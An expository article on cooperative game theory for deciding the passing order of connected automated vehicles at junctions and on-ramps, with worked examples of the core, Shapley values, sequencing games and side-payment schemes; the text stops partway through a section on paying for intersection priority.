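# Cooperative game theory for deciding which vehicle goes first, and what happens when some drivers do not cooperate

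## Conflict points, passing order and the idea of a cooperative game

Cooperative game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how people or machines that can make binding agreements form groups and divide what each group gains. Traffic researchers have used it to decide the order in which several vehicles should pass when their paths cross or merge. A traffic light, a sign or a driver's wave usually settles this order. Connected automated vehicles (CAVs), which drive themselves and exchange data with other vehicles or with roadside equipment, could instead agree among themselves on the order that is best for the group as a whole.

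Three vehicles approach a four-way junction without signals, in a country that drives on the right. A truck from the south will turn left, and cars from the west and north will go straight on. Each vehicle's path crosses the other two. The truck arrives a moment before the west car, and the west car a moment before the north car, so at least two of them will have to wait.

### Where paths meet

A conflict point is a spot where two streams of traffic cross, merge or split. According to *Selecting Optimum Intersection or Interchange Alternatives* (Hummer, 2023), a guide for North Carolina's road designers, engineers count conflict points because they can cause crashes and delay. At each one, a vehicle has to act to avoid hitting another, often by braking or stopping.

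A standard four-leg junction has 32 conflict points between motor vehicles: 16 where paths cross, 8 where they merge and 8 where they diverge. The Federal Highway Administration's *Signalized Intersections* (2004) gives the same total, and counts nine at a three-leg junction. A roundabout has eight, none of them crossings. *Game Theoretic Application to Intersection Management*, a 2023 review by Qin, Ji and colleagues, divides the 16 crossings into twelve that involve a left turn and four where straight-ahead traffic from one road crosses straight-ahead traffic from the other. The truck's left turn accounts for two of the twelve, and the two cars' paths cross at one of the four.

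The diverging points matter little for priority, because vehicles are already following one another in a line when their path splits in two. That leaves 24 points where two paths cross or merge. For questions of priority, "conflict point" means a point of this kind, which only one vehicle can use at a time.

Traffic lights give competing streams of traffic separate times to cross. This reduces the junction's capacity. Hummer estimates that each critical phase of a signal adds about five seconds to the cycle when the junction goes unused.

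### Who goes first

The passing order is the sequence in which vehicles use a conflict point, and a vehicle's priority is its place in that sequence. The simplest rule is first come, first served, where vehicles pass in the order they arrive. It takes almost no computing, is easy to understand, and is the usual baseline for more sophisticated methods.

Letting vehicles pass in order of arrival can also waste a lot of time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the truck needs six seconds to clear the middle of the junction, each car needs two, and only one vehicle can be in the middle at once. In order of arrival, the truck does not wait, the west car waits six seconds and the north car waits eight, for a total of 14 seconds. If the two cars go first, the west car does not wait, the north car waits two seconds and the truck waits four. The total wait falls to six seconds, which saves the group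 eight seconds but makes the truck wait four seconds longer.

Three vehicles can cross in only six orders, few enough to check by hand. With ten there are 3,628,800, minus those in which a vehicle would have to overtake another in its own lane. Each order also needs a speed plan for every vehicle, so the problem combines either-or choices (who goes before whom) with continuous ones (speeds). Mathematicians call such a problem a mixed-integer program. Faris, Falcone and Zanon (2023) report in *A Sensitivity-based Heuristic for Vehicle Priority Assignment at Intersections* that earlier work proved this vehicle-ordering problem NP-hard. In practice, no known method solves every case without the computing time growing explosively as vehicles are added. Qin and colleagues point out that traffic also keeps arriving. The best order for three vehicles may no longer be the best when a fourth appears.

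NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so a computer may well solve a quiet junction exactly. For busier junctions, researchers look for faster methods that give results between the exact answer and first come, first served, which Faris and colleagues describe as far from optimal in various scenarios. They built their own method because a human-driven vehicle, which no system can control, may suddenly slow down and force the other vehicles to reorder. It estimates how much the human-driven vehicle's behaviour would worsen a planned order, and uses the estimate to choose a better one. In simulation, it ran much faster than the full optimisation, came close to its result and did far better than first come, first served.

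### Two kinds of game

Drivers will not necessarily follow the passing order that is best for the group, which is why game theory is useful here. A game in this theory consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player that depends on what all of them do.

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, drew the distinction between cooperative and non-cooperative games that game theorists still use. In a non-cooperative game, each participant acts independently, without collaboration or communication. In a cooperative game, the players may communicate and form coalitions "which will be enforced by an umpire". A coalition is a set of players who act on one joint plan, and the grand coalition contains all of them. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, distinguishes the two by the promises players can make. Players in a non-cooperative game can also reach agreements,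 but only self-enforcing ones, which each party still wants to keep when it is time to act.

In non-cooperative game theory, an analyst of the junction looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. Passing in order of arrival is an equilibrium, because a car that refused to wait would hit the truck, and a truck that held back would only lose time. Letting the cars go first is also an equilibrium, because the truck would hit them if it did not wait. To predict which order occurs, the analyst needs more detail, such as who commits first or what the highway code prescribes. Serrano considers the ability to model such details the strength of the non-cooperative approach, and the sensitivity of its predictions to them its weakness.

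A cooperative analysis assumes that the three vehicles can make a binding agreement. It leaves out their strategic manoeuvring and works out how much they gain from the agreement and how the gain is divided. A roadside controller, or software that the driver cannot override, might enforce the agreement. Fewer studies have taken this approach so far. Qin and colleagues selected 88 articles published between 2005 and 2023, and classified nine studies under cooperative games and more than fifty under non-cooperative ones.

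### What a coalition is worth

A cooperative game is a pair (N, v), where N is the set of players and the characteristic function v assigns to each coalition S the total value v(S) that its members can secure by acting together. The empty coalition has value zero.

For the junction, a coalition's value is the number of seconds of waiting it saves compared with the order of arrival. Its members can swap places only with a neighbour in the queue who also belongs to it. A vehicle alone saves nothing. The truck and the west car save four seconds by swapping, because the truck then waits two seconds instead of the car waiting six. The two cars save nothing by swapping, since they take the same time to cross. The truck and the north car also save nothing, because the west car is between them and they cannot swap. All three together save eight seconds.

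Serrano points out that this set-up assumes the players outside S cannot stop S from getting its value. The rule about neighbours makes this true in the model, where an outsider keeps its place in the queue. On the road, an outsider who brakes or cuts in can wipe out the four seconds that the other two had agreed on. Much of the problem that uncooperative drivers pose for the theory is that they break this assumption.

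Adding up seconds across vehicles also assumes that one member can compensate another. Games that allow such side payments have transferable utility. Nash thought it unnecessarily restrictive to include this in the definition of a cooperative game. Nobody can transfer a saved second to a truck, so a payment between vehicles has to be in money or credit, and a second is not worth the same to everyone. Qin and colleagues give the example of a traveller with a flight to catch, who generally values time more than one going to the shops.

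A game is superadditive if two coalitions with no member in common never lose by merging:

v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T)

This is usually plausible for vehicles, because two groups that merge can always keep their separate plans. It would fail if the computing or radio traffic needed to coordinate the larger group caused enough delay to cancel the gain.

### Stable shares and fair shares

Each member i of the grand coalition receives a share xᵢ of its gain. Individual rationality requires xᵢ to be at least v({i}), so that no vehicle is worse off in the coalition than alone, counting any payment. Without payment, the order with the cars in front fails this condition because it delays the truck by four seconds. It meets the condition if the cars compensate the truck for at least that delay.

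The core applies the same requirement to groups. *Cores of Convex Games* (Oyama, 2023) defines it as the set of divisions of the gain in which the shares add up to v(N) and the members of every coalition S together receive at least v(S). No group of vehicles could then do better by making its own deal. At the junction, the truck and the west car can gain four seconds without the north car, so the north car can receive at most four of the eight.

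Some games have an empty core. In Serrano's example, any two of three players can take the whole prize of 1. A division in the core must therefore give every pair at least 1, which requires the three shares to add up to at least 1.5, more than the prize. Similarly, if any two of three vehicles at a junction could capture the whole saving, every way of dividing it would leave some pair able to do better on their own.

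The Shapley value gives each player a single figure, where the core may contain many divisions or none. Imagine that the members join the coalition one at a time, in random order, and that each receives whatever it adds on arrival. The Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. With n players, the formula in the lecture slides of Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, comes to:

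φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The last bracket is i's marginal contribution, the value it adds to S, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S have joined before i. These joining orders are used only in the calculation and are unrelated to the order in which vehicles cross.

The case for calling this share fair rests on four axioms, and the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all of them:

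- Efficiency: the members divide the whole gain, with nothing left over.
- Symmetry: two vehicles that add the same amount to every coalition receive the same.
- Null player: a vehicle that adds nothing to any coalition, for instance because its path conflicts with nobody's, receives nothing.
- Additivity: the share in two games combined is the sum of the shares in each, so a vehicle's credit for two unconnected junctions is the credit for one plus the credit for the other.

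Coalition values can be difficult to compute in practice. Ten vehicles can form 1,023 different coalitions, and finding the value of each may require solving a hard ordering problem of the kind described above.

A fair division need not be a stable one. In Serrano's three-player game the Shapley value gives everyone a third. Any two players then hold two thirds between them and could walk off with the whole. The two ideas are sure to agree in what mathematicians call a convex game, where for any two coalitions

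v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T)

Equivalently, a player's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition it joins gets bigger. *Cores of convex games* (1971) describes convex games in its summary as those in which "the incentives for joining a coalition increase as the coalition grows". The junction game is convex. For example, the west car adds four seconds by joining the truck alone, and eight by joining the truck and the north car.

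Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, showed that in a convex game the Shapley value is the centre of gravity of the core's extreme points, and therefore lies in the core. Oyama's notes give a short proof that it lies in the core. The players join one at a time, in any order, and each receives its marginal contribution. For any coalition S, each member joined a group that contained all the earlier members of S and perhaps others, so by convexity it added at least as much as it would have added to those earlier members alone. The payments to S therefore total at least v(S), as the core requires. The Shapley value is the average of these payments over all orders, and an average of divisions in the core is also in the core.

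This result is attractive for traffic because one formula would give shares that are fair by the four axioms and that no group of vehicles has reason to reject. But convexity depends on the characteristic function, so it must be proved for each way of measuring what vehicles gain. It holds for the three invented vehicles in a queue, but it may not hold at a real junction.

### What it means for every vehicle to cooperate

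A model in which every agent cooperates can rest on up to three separate assumptions: that each vehicle shares true information, that it follows the assigned passing order, and that it accepts its assigned share of the gain.

The coordinator first needs true information, such as the six seconds the truck needs and perhaps how much a delay matters to the people on board. Qin and colleagues find that most studies assume complete information, in which every player knows every other player's options and payoffs. They warn that self-interested players may misreport what only they know. For example, if urgent trips get priority, a driver has a reason to claim that a trip is urgent.

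Following the order means that the truck holds back and the west car goes when its turn comes. Cooperative game theory assumes they will, because it treats agreements as binding. But a human driver can break the order without bad intent, just by slowing down at the wrong moment.

Whether the truck's owner accepts the share depends on what they think of the arrangement afterwards. Qin and colleagues call most traffic management strategies altruistic because they often make vehicles wait for the good of the whole without compensation. A haulage firm might tolerate that at one junction but leave the scheme after a year of it.

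Drivers and operators can cooperate in one way but not in another. A driver with no radio reports nothing but may still obey a sign that shows whose turn it is, and a fleet operator can follow every instruction exactly on time while lying about how urgent its trips are. Individual rationality and the core concern only whether members accept their shares. Both are based on a characteristic function that assumes members report truthfully and keep their agreements.

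Researchers take four positions on how much cooperation a coordination system may assume. Some treat all the vehicles at a junction as one cooperating group and look for the passing order that is best for the group as a whole. Others hold that giving way puts a vehicle at a disadvantage, for which it should be compensated. A third group lets each vehicle choose which coalition to join, if any. The most sceptical researchers assume no cooperation and plan for drivers who act in their own interest.

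## The case for treating all vehicles as one cooperating group

Researchers who treat all the vehicles at a junction as one group rely on engineers being able to program connected automated vehicles, unlike human drivers, to slow down whenever a coordinator instructs them to. If every vehicle is programmed to comply, the coordinator only has to find the passing order with the lowest total cost and send it to the vehicles.

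Communication also removes the need to guess whether another vehicle will give way. *Coordinating CAV Swarms at Intersections with a Deep Learning Model* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2022), for example, assumes that CAVs know their surroundings fully, share their positions, speeds and intended routes, and receive instructions from a roadside unit at once.

Selfish driving, on the other hand, can leave everyone worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two drivers reach a merge together. If both ease off slightly, each loses one second. If only one eases off, that driver loses three seconds and the other none. If both speed up, they have to brake hard and lose two seconds each. Whatever the other does, each driver does better by speeding up, so both lose two seconds when they could have lost one. *Cooperative Driving of Connected Autonomous Vehicles in Heterogeneous Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Hang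 and colleagues, 2023) likewise warns that drivers' rational choices can produce the opposite of what is best for society, and proposes cooperation between CAVs as a remedy.

### From joint cost to passing order

At a motorway on-ramp, two streams of traffic meet at a single conflict point, which makes it a good place to follow the method step by step. Jing and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperative Game Approach to Optimal Merging Sequence and On-Ramp Merging Control*, model the CAVs near the ramp as players who seek the lowest joint cost. That cost combines travel time, fuel consumption and passenger comfort. In general form, it is:

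J = Σᵢ (a × timeᵢ + b × fuelᵢ + c × discomfortᵢ)

The sum runs over all the vehicles, and a, b and c are weights. Researchers often measure discomfort by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. If a designer gives time a high weight, vehicles will accelerate hard to save a second.

To price a candidate order, the coordinator has to know how each vehicle would drive in it. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperative Game Approach to Merging Sequence and Optimal Trajectory Planning*, apply the same approach to junctions without signals. They calculate each trajectory with Pontryagin's minimum principle, a set of conditions that the best trajectory must satisfy. The mathematics is easiest to see with a simpler cost, which *Combining Cooperative Re-Routing with Intersection Coordination for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2025) uses for each vehicle:

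½ ∫ u(t)² dt + w × T

Here u is acceleration, T is the time at which the vehicle leaves the area, and w is the weight on time. The first term penalises hard acceleration and braking, and serves as a proxy for energy use. Pontryagin's principle assigns a multiplier, called a costate, to the vehicle's position and another to its speed. The position costate is constant, the speed costate changes at a constant rate, and the best acceleration is minus the speed costate. If nothing obstructs the vehicle, its acceleration therefore follows a straight line over time. If it has to wait for another vehicle to clear the conflict point, its acceleration follows two straight lines that join when it reaches that point. In both cases a computer can solve for the trajectory directly.

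The vehicles also need a minimum safe gap. Wang and colleagues derive it from the states of neighbouring vehicles. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *A Grouping Based Cooperative Driving Strategy for CAVs Merging Problems*, use fixed values of 1.5 seconds between vehicles from the same road and 2 seconds between vehicles from different roads. For any given order, the first vehicle enters the merge as early as it can, and each later vehicle enters at:

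max(entry time of the vehicle ahead + gap, own earliest possible time)

Suppose two main-road cars, M1 and M2, could reach the merge at 0 and 1.5 seconds, and two ramp cars, R1 and R2, at 0.5 and 2 seconds. With no overtaking, six orders are possible. The table shows how many seconds each car would lose in each order, based on the gaps from Xu and colleagues.

| Passing order | M1 | M2 | R1 | R2 | Total |
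|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, R1, M2, R2 (first come, first served) | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 8 |
| M1, M2, R1, R2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| M1, R1, R2, M2 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7 |
| R1, M1, M2, R2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| R1, M1, R2, M2 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 10 |
| R1, R2, M1, M2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

First come, first served alternates between the two roads, so the longer gap applies three times. The best order for the group sends both main-road cars first and needs the longer gap only once.

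With more vehicles, the coordinator cannot evaluate every possible order. Jing and colleagues split the game among many vehicles into several two-player games. They predict the pay-offs of the possible strategies, set them out in a matrix and choose the strategy with the best pay-off. The vehicles then follow the corresponding trajectories. Wang and colleagues use the same split and adjust the order as the game's results change.

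Deciding the order one pair at a time can miss the order with the least total delay. Suppose a ramp car can reach the merge at 0 seconds, and two main-road cars can reach it at 0.1 and 1.6 seconds. For the ramp car and the first main-road car alone, letting the ramp car go first causes less delay, 1.9 seconds instead of 2.1. But this also delays the second main-road car, bringing the total to 3.8 seconds. Sending both main-road cars first would delay only the ramp car, by 3.6 seconds.

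### Gains in simulation

Jing and colleagues compared their controller with two others in simulation and report that it can reduce fuel consumption and travel time and improve ride comfort. Wang and colleagues report lower fuel consumption than under first come, first served. They also report smoother traffic, but they compared it with simulated traffic that had no coordination, which is a weaker baseline.

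In *Conflict Resolution Model of Automated Vehicles Based on Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Optimization* (2022), cooperative decisions at junctions cut the average delay by one to two seconds per vehicle, or about 5%, compared with non-cooperative ones. This implies that vehicles lost roughly 20 to 40 seconds each without cooperation. In *Collaborative method of vehicle conflict resolution in merging area for intelligent expressway*, a cooperative game lowered the "virtual payment cost" of resolving conflicts by 9% to 14%, a constructed measure that does not translate directly into seconds or litres of fuel. In simulations with CAVs alone, Fang and colleagues found higher average speeds with cooperation than under first come, first served at every traffic volume they tested.

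Vehicles may not be able to communicate as well as these methods require. Qin and colleagues warn that fast-moving vehicles often drop out of radio networks, and that too many messages can overload a network in dense traffic. They think a junction could become highly disorganised if the network were unreliable or vehicles did not follow their instructions accurately.

### Negotiating priority

Vehicles can also help set the order. *Game-theory-inspired hierarchical distributed control strategy for cooperative intersection considering priority negotiation* describes a three-layer system. The top layer looks for the most efficient of the Pareto-optimal orders, those where no other order would benefit one vehicle without making another worse off. In the middle layer, the vehicles bargain over how to drive, given their negotiated priorities. The bottom layer turns the result into smooth movements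 using model predictive control, which repeatedly updates a short-term plan.

The designers tested the system with hardware in the loop, which connects real equipment to a simulation. They first fixed the priorities and compared their bargaining method with a Nash game and a greedy method, then compared negotiated priorities with fixed ones. They report better traffic efficiency without loss of safety.

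Pareto-optimality rules out very little when vehicles compete for the same few seconds. All six orders in the table are Pareto-optimal, including the one with a total wait of 10 seconds, because any switch to another order makes at least one car wait longer. A negotiation therefore needs another rule to choose among them, such as minimizing the total wait.

*A Vehicle-Infrastructure Multi-layer Cooperative Decision-making Framework* (2025) divides vehicles into groups before they negotiate. The vehicles in each group settle on a crossing order based on their individual preferences, and a further step combines these orders into one for the whole junction. This accounts for each vehicle's preferences but does not by itself guarantee any vehicle an acceptable wait.

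### The cost of searching the orders

Xu and colleagues report that checking every possible order works well only for fewer than 12 vehicles. Their merging model uses a yes-or-no variable for each pair of vehicles from different roads to record which one goes first. With n₁ vehicles on one road and n₂ on the other, these variables have 2^(n₁n₂) possible combinations of values.

Zhang and colleagues say that searching every possible passing order for 20 CAVs at a junction takes days. They put the number of orders for 40 CAVs at about 8 × 10⁴⁷. This figure is 40 factorial, so it includes orders in which a car would have to overtake the one ahead in its own lane. Excluding those orders would leave about 5 × 10²¹ for ten vehicles in each of four lanes, still far too many to check.

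Grouping vehicles reduces the number of orders to check. Xu and colleagues treat vehicles that follow one another closely as a single unit, because letting another car cut in between them rarely helps. They start with a gap threshold of 1.5 seconds and raise it in steps of 0.1 until no more than 12 groups remain. In one example, seven vehicles form four groups, and the number of orders falls from 5,040 to six.

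The risk is that the best order may split a group. Xu and colleagues calculated a 1.3% chance of this for four cars, with one car arriving every five seconds on each road and a gap of 2.5 seconds between cars from different roads. The calculation becomes impractical for many vehicles. Serving vehicles in groups can also waste time on quiet roads. Fang and colleagues found that a simple batch method did worse than first come, first served when traffic was below 200 vehicles per hour in each lane.

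Another approach is to search only the promising orders. *Cooperative Driving at Unsignalized Intersections Using Tree Search* (2019) represents the possible orders as a tree and uses the limited planning time to search the branches most likely to contain the best one. Zhang and colleagues' AlphaOrder adds a neural network that proposes good orders, which a tree search then improves for a tenth of a second. They trained a separate network for each number of vehicles, on 200,000 scenarios each. For 40 vehicles, AlphaOrder took 0.14 seconds to find an order comparable to the best one from 50 days of partial enumeration. Because the enumeration was partial, neither order is certain to be close to the true optimum.

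*Two-dimensional Decompositions of High-dimensional Configurations for Efficient Multi-vehicle Coordination at Intelligent Intersections* (2025) also reduces the search for all-CAV traffic, by coordinating pairs of vehicles, then pairs of pairs, and so on. For N vehicles, this requires solving N − 1 two-dimensional problems for each arrangement of the pairs. Many arrangements are equivalent, because it makes no difference which member of a pair is listed first. By the paper's formula, ten vehicles leave 14,175 arrangements to check instead of 3,628,800, but twenty vehicles would still leave about nine trillion.

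*Cyclic Modulation Control of Multi-Conflict Connected Automated Traffic* (2026) manages streams of traffic instead of ordering individual vehicles. The CAVs on each path gather at a "phantom" signal until enough have arrived to form a platoon, then leave at the maximum rate and travel at free-flow speed. Each path's signal opens with its own time offset so that platoons don't meet at a conflict point. The method has red and green intervals, so it resembles a software traffic light more than a negotiation between vehicles. The same calculation can cover several connected junctions.

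### What the word "game" adds

A method that minimises only the total cost, without sharing anything out among the vehicles, does not seem to be a game, because an engineer could remove every mention of players and pay-offs and still get the same passing order. For example, *A Novel On-Ramp Merging Strategy for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) presents a centralised approach "based on game theory" that optimises overall fuel consumption and total travel time. Such a method needs only the value of the grand coalition and does not show what smaller groups could achieve on their own, so nobody can use it to check whether a division of the gain lies in the core.

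Some methods calculate the costs of smaller coalitions. *Cooperative Decision Making of Connected Automated Vehicles at Multi-lane Merging Zone* (2021) considers three vehicles. When each acts alone, it minimises its own cost. When two form a coalition, they minimise the sum of their costs while the third still minimises its own. Comparing these cases shows the value of each coalition, which joint optimisation alone does not.

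Defenders of the term can reply that a cooperative game imposes conditions that ordinary optimisation does not. Qin and colleagues define it as a game in which no player does worse by cooperating. Fang and colleagues include superadditivity and individual rationality among their requirements. If a method met both, cooperating would leave neither the group as a whole nor any single vehicle worse off.

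The order with the least total waiting time never makes the group wait longer than first come, first served, which is itself one of the possible orders. But it can make individual vehicles wait longer. In the table, R1 waits 1.5 seconds longer under this order than under first come, first served. Every other alternative to first come, first served also makes at least one vehicle worse off. A coordinator that strictly imposed individual rationality without payments would therefore have to keep the order of arrival and give up the two seconds it could have saved.

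Fang and colleagues write their conditions as inequalities but do not include them as constraints in the objective or the algorithm. The algorithm goes through the possible allocations of priority and picks the one with the highest total reward. A further condition, which they call group rationality, only defines the system's goal as the sum of the individual rewards. They therefore assume individual rationality without verifying it. Jing and colleagues and Wang and colleagues similarly aim for the lowest global cost, which not every vehicle would necessarily accept.

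Whether a vehicle loses under a joint plan also depends on what the plan is compared with. In uncoordinated traffic, vehicles may stop and start repeatedly, so a joint plan could leave all of them better off, even those that lose their place in the queue. Researchers could test this by reporting results for each vehicle with and without the plan, as well as the averages. The issue matters less where one company owns every vehicle, since all the gains and losses fall on that company. Zhang and colleagues suggest using their method for automated guided vehicles and drones, which may well have a single owner.

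*A Universal Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making Approach in Structured Roads* (2024) gives the game a larger role by turning a joint optimisation problem into a potential game, in which one shared function rises whenever a player changes its action to improve its own pay-off. The vehicles improve their plans in turn, each taking the others' latest plans as given, until they reach a Nash equilibrium. The stated advantage is that no vehicle has to sacrifice its own pay-off to improve the overall result.

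But a Nash equilibrium may not be the best outcome for the group. If the truck and two cars at the four-way junction improve their plans one at a time, they could settle on going in order of arrival and miss the eight-second saving.

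## The case for paying vehicles to give way

The passing order with the lowest total cost often makes some vehicles wait longer than they would if vehicles went in order of arrival. Some researchers argue that owners will keep accepting such orders only if those whose vehicles gain time pay those whose vehicles lose it. The theory behind this view began with queues in general, such as jobs waiting for a machine, and traffic researchers later applied it to junctions.

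### Dividing what a better order saves

Curiel, Pederzoli and Tijs (1989) started this line of research with *Sequencing games*. In a sequencing game, customers queue for a machine that serves one at a time, and each customer loses a fixed amount of money per unit of time until its job is done. They can change places and share what they save. A conflict point is similar to the machine because only one vehicle can use it at a time.

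In an invented example, cars A and B and bus C reach a conflict point from three different roads, in that order. Each car occupies the point for two seconds and the bus for four. Each second before a vehicle clears the point costs 1 cent for A, 2 cents for B and 8 cents for C, which is full of passengers. If they go in order of arrival, they clear the point after 2, 4 and 8 seconds, at a total cost of 2 + 8 + 64 = 74 cents.

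The total cost is lowest when vehicles go in descending order of their cost per second divided by the time they occupy the point. The ratios are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, so the best order is C, B, A. The vehicles then clear the point after 4, 6 and 8 seconds, at a cost of 32 + 12 + 8 = 52 cents, which saves the group 22 cents.

To divide the saving, it helps to trace it to pairs of vehicles. When vehicle i is directly ahead of vehicle j and they swap, j clears the point earlier by the time i would have taken, and i clears it later by the time j takes. With p for the time a vehicle occupies the point and c for its cost per second, the swap saves:

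gᵢⱼ = cⱼ × pᵢ − cᵢ × pⱼ

The gain from swapping is 2 cents for A and B, 12 for A and C, and 8 for B and C. Changing the order from A, B, C to C, B, A by swapping neighbours swaps each pair exactly once, so the three gains add up to the full 22 cents.

The simplest rule splits each pair's gain equally between the two vehicles. A gets 1 + 6 = 7 cents, B gets 1 + 4 = 5 and C gets 6 + 4 = 10. The vehicles reach these net gains through payments. C clears the point four seconds earlier, which is worth 32 cents, so it pays 22 and keeps 10. A clears it six seconds later, loses 6 cents and receives 13. B clears it two seconds later, loses 4 cents and receives 9.

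This division lies in the core, meaning that no vehicle or group of vehicles would gain by leaving the arrangement. Each vehicle alone would save nothing. A and B could save 2 cents by themselves but together receive 12, and B and C could save 8 but receive 15. A and C could save nothing without B, which stands between them.

Tsay, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Principle in the Reordering Problem*, argue for equal splitting by considering what happens when someone drops out of the queue. They require that A's departure change C's gain by the same amount as C's departure changes A's. In the example, C's gain would fall from 10 cents to 4 without A, and A's would fall from 7 to 1 without C, so each would lose 6 cents. They prove that, for customers with equal service times, only equal splitting meets this requirement along with three basic ones, which include choosing an efficient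 order and balancing the payments.

The Shapley value divides the same 22 cents differently, giving 5 to A, 9 to B and 8 to C. B does better because the swap between A and C needs its consent, since putting a four-second bus ahead of B in place of a two-second car would delay B by two seconds. The 12 cents gained from that swap therefore depend on all three vehicles. *Operations Research Games* (Borm, Hamers and Hendrickx, 2001) explains that the Shapley value shares a gain equally among the players when all of them are needed to produce it, so each vehicle gets 4 cents. The other two gains involve only neighbours, who split them equally as before.

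This division is also in the core, since A and B together receive 14 cents, B and C 17, and A and C 13. The same holds for every game of this form. A coalition's value is the sum of the gains of all pairs that it contains along with every vehicle between them. As a coalition grows, a vehicle joining it completes at least as many of these sets, so the vehicle's contribution never shrinks. The game is therefore convex, which means its Shapley value is in the core.

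Stability allows a range of payments from the bus. Tsay and colleagues also study two extreme rules, one that gives the whole gain from a swap to the customer who gives way and one that gives it to the customer who moves up. In the example, C would pay 32 cents under the first rule and 12 cents under the second. Both divisions are in the core, and so is any mixture of them.

The core is non-empty here partly because A and C cannot swap without B. If they could, they would save 26 cents between them and cost B 4 cents. They could then demand more than the 22 cents that all three save together, so no division would satisfy everyone. *The stable gain splitting rule for sequencing situations* (Slikker, 2023) partly relaxes the rule about neighbours by giving coalitions more ways to rearrange themselves, and proposes a division that always lies in the core of the resulting "relaxed" games.

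Some owners may object to a long wait even if they are paid for it. *Partitioning Sequencing Situations and Games* (Gerichhausen and Hamers, 2007) limits how many later arrivals can move ahead of an earlier batch. The resulting games remain convex, so the limit does not endanger stability. In an example with eight jobs in two batches of four, at most two jobs from the later batch may move ahead. The best permitted order reduces the total completion time from 201 to 143. Without the limit, the total could fall to 140, only 3 less.

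The model assumes that each vehicle occupies the conflict point for a fixed time, whichever vehicle goes before it. At a real merge, vehicles from different roads may need a longer gap than vehicles from the same road, so the time depends on the order. The saving from a swap then depends on the other vehicles nearby, so the simple sum over pairs no longer holds.

### Does a vehicle own its place?

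Sequencing games treat a vehicle's place in the order of arrival as its property, which others must buy. In *A characterization of the Shapley value in queueing problems*, Maniquet (2003) also holds that those who wait should receive money, but no customer in that model has a prior claim to any place. The characteristic function therefore defines a coalition's value as minus the lowest waiting cost its members could achieve if they went before everyone else.

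For customers with equal service times, Chun and Hokari (2007), in *On the Coincidence of the Shapley Value and the Nucleolus*, write the payment to customer i as:

tᵢ = (kᵢ − 1) × θᵢ / 2 − Σ θⱼ / 2

Here kᵢ is customer i's position in the efficient queue, θᵢ is its cost of waiting for one service period, and the sum covers the customers behind it. Each customer receives half its own waiting cost for every customer ahead and pays half the waiting cost of every customer behind.

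Chun and Hokari show that the Shapley value stays simple when service times differ. Each vehicle bears half of the lowest waiting cost for every pair it belongs to. If only A and B were present, B would go first and A's two-second wait would cost 2 cents. With only A and C, A's wait would cost 4 cents, and with only B and C, B's wait would cost 8. A therefore bears 3 cents, B 5 and C 6. In the order C, B, A, waiting costs A 6 cents, B 8 and C nothing, so C pays 6 cents, and A and B receive 3 each.

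The bus thus pays 6 cents instead of 24, although both figures come from the Shapley value. Chun and Hokari describe a third version, in which a coalition's value is calculated as if its members go after everyone else. With the three vehicles, C then pays 16 cents. The table compares the results in cents, with net gains measured against the order of arrival.

| Rule | C pays | A receives | B receives | A's net gain | B's net gain | C's net gain |
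|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splitting, vehicles own their places | 22 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| Shapley value, vehicles own their places | 24 | 11 | 13 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Shapley value, no prior places, coalition goes first | 6 | 3 | 3 | −3 | −1 | 26 |
| Shapley value, no prior places, coalition goes last | 16 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 16 |

A and B would reject the 6-cent payment if they could insist on the order of arrival. If no vehicle had a right to go first, they would have no grounds to object to losing their place. The four axioms behind the Shapley value cannot settle whether vehicles have such a right, because they apply only once someone has chosen the characteristic function.

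*Generalized Sequencing Games* (1996) offers an alternative to *Sequencing games* and Maniquet's model. It covers customers who will have a place in an initial order but do not yet know which one, and assigns them the expected savings. This might suit vehicles that sign up to a scheme long before they know when they will reach a junction.

Maniquet's version is more practical because, as Chun and Hokari point out, its Shapley value requires only the cost for each pair of customers. Ten vehicles form 45 pairs but 1,023 coalitions. Chun and Hokari also prove that this Shapley value coincides with the nucleolus, the division that minimizes the largest complaint of any coalition, then the next largest, and so on.

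### A market for priority

Lin and Jabari (2020), in *Pay for intersection priority*, apply side payments to connected vehicles at a junction. Each vehicle reports its value of time, which is what its occupants would pay to save a given amount of travel time. Their main argument for payments is that the controller cannot check these reports. If it gives priority to high values without charging, vehicles will overstate their values, honest users will leave, and the scheme will become ordinary traffic control. They compare this to Akerlof's market for "lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones.

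At each update, perhaps every ten seconds or whenever a vehicle arrives, the controller compares its current plan with a new one. Vehicles that would save time under the new plan are payers, those that would lose time are payees, and the rest are indifferent. A vehicle that does not take part counts as indifferent, and its time is valued at zero. Let G be the total value of the time the payers save, and L the total value of the time the payees lose. The new plan benefits the two groups together if G is greater than L.

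A two-player cooperative game between the payers and the payees then determines how much money changes hands. Each group names the plan it wants, and if they disagree, the controller tosses a fair coin to choose between the two plans. Lin and Jabari measure payoffs relative to the average result of that toss, so the new plan is worth G/2 to the payers and −L/2 to the payees, while the old plan is worth −G/2 to the payers and L/2 to the payees.

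A threat strategy is what a group would do if negotiations failed. A strong threat improves a group's share of the bargain, so the payers try to maximize their fallback payoff minus the payees', and the payees try to minimize it. Each group therefore threatens to insist on its preferred plan. If they don't reach an agreement, the coin decides, and both groups expect a payoff of zero.

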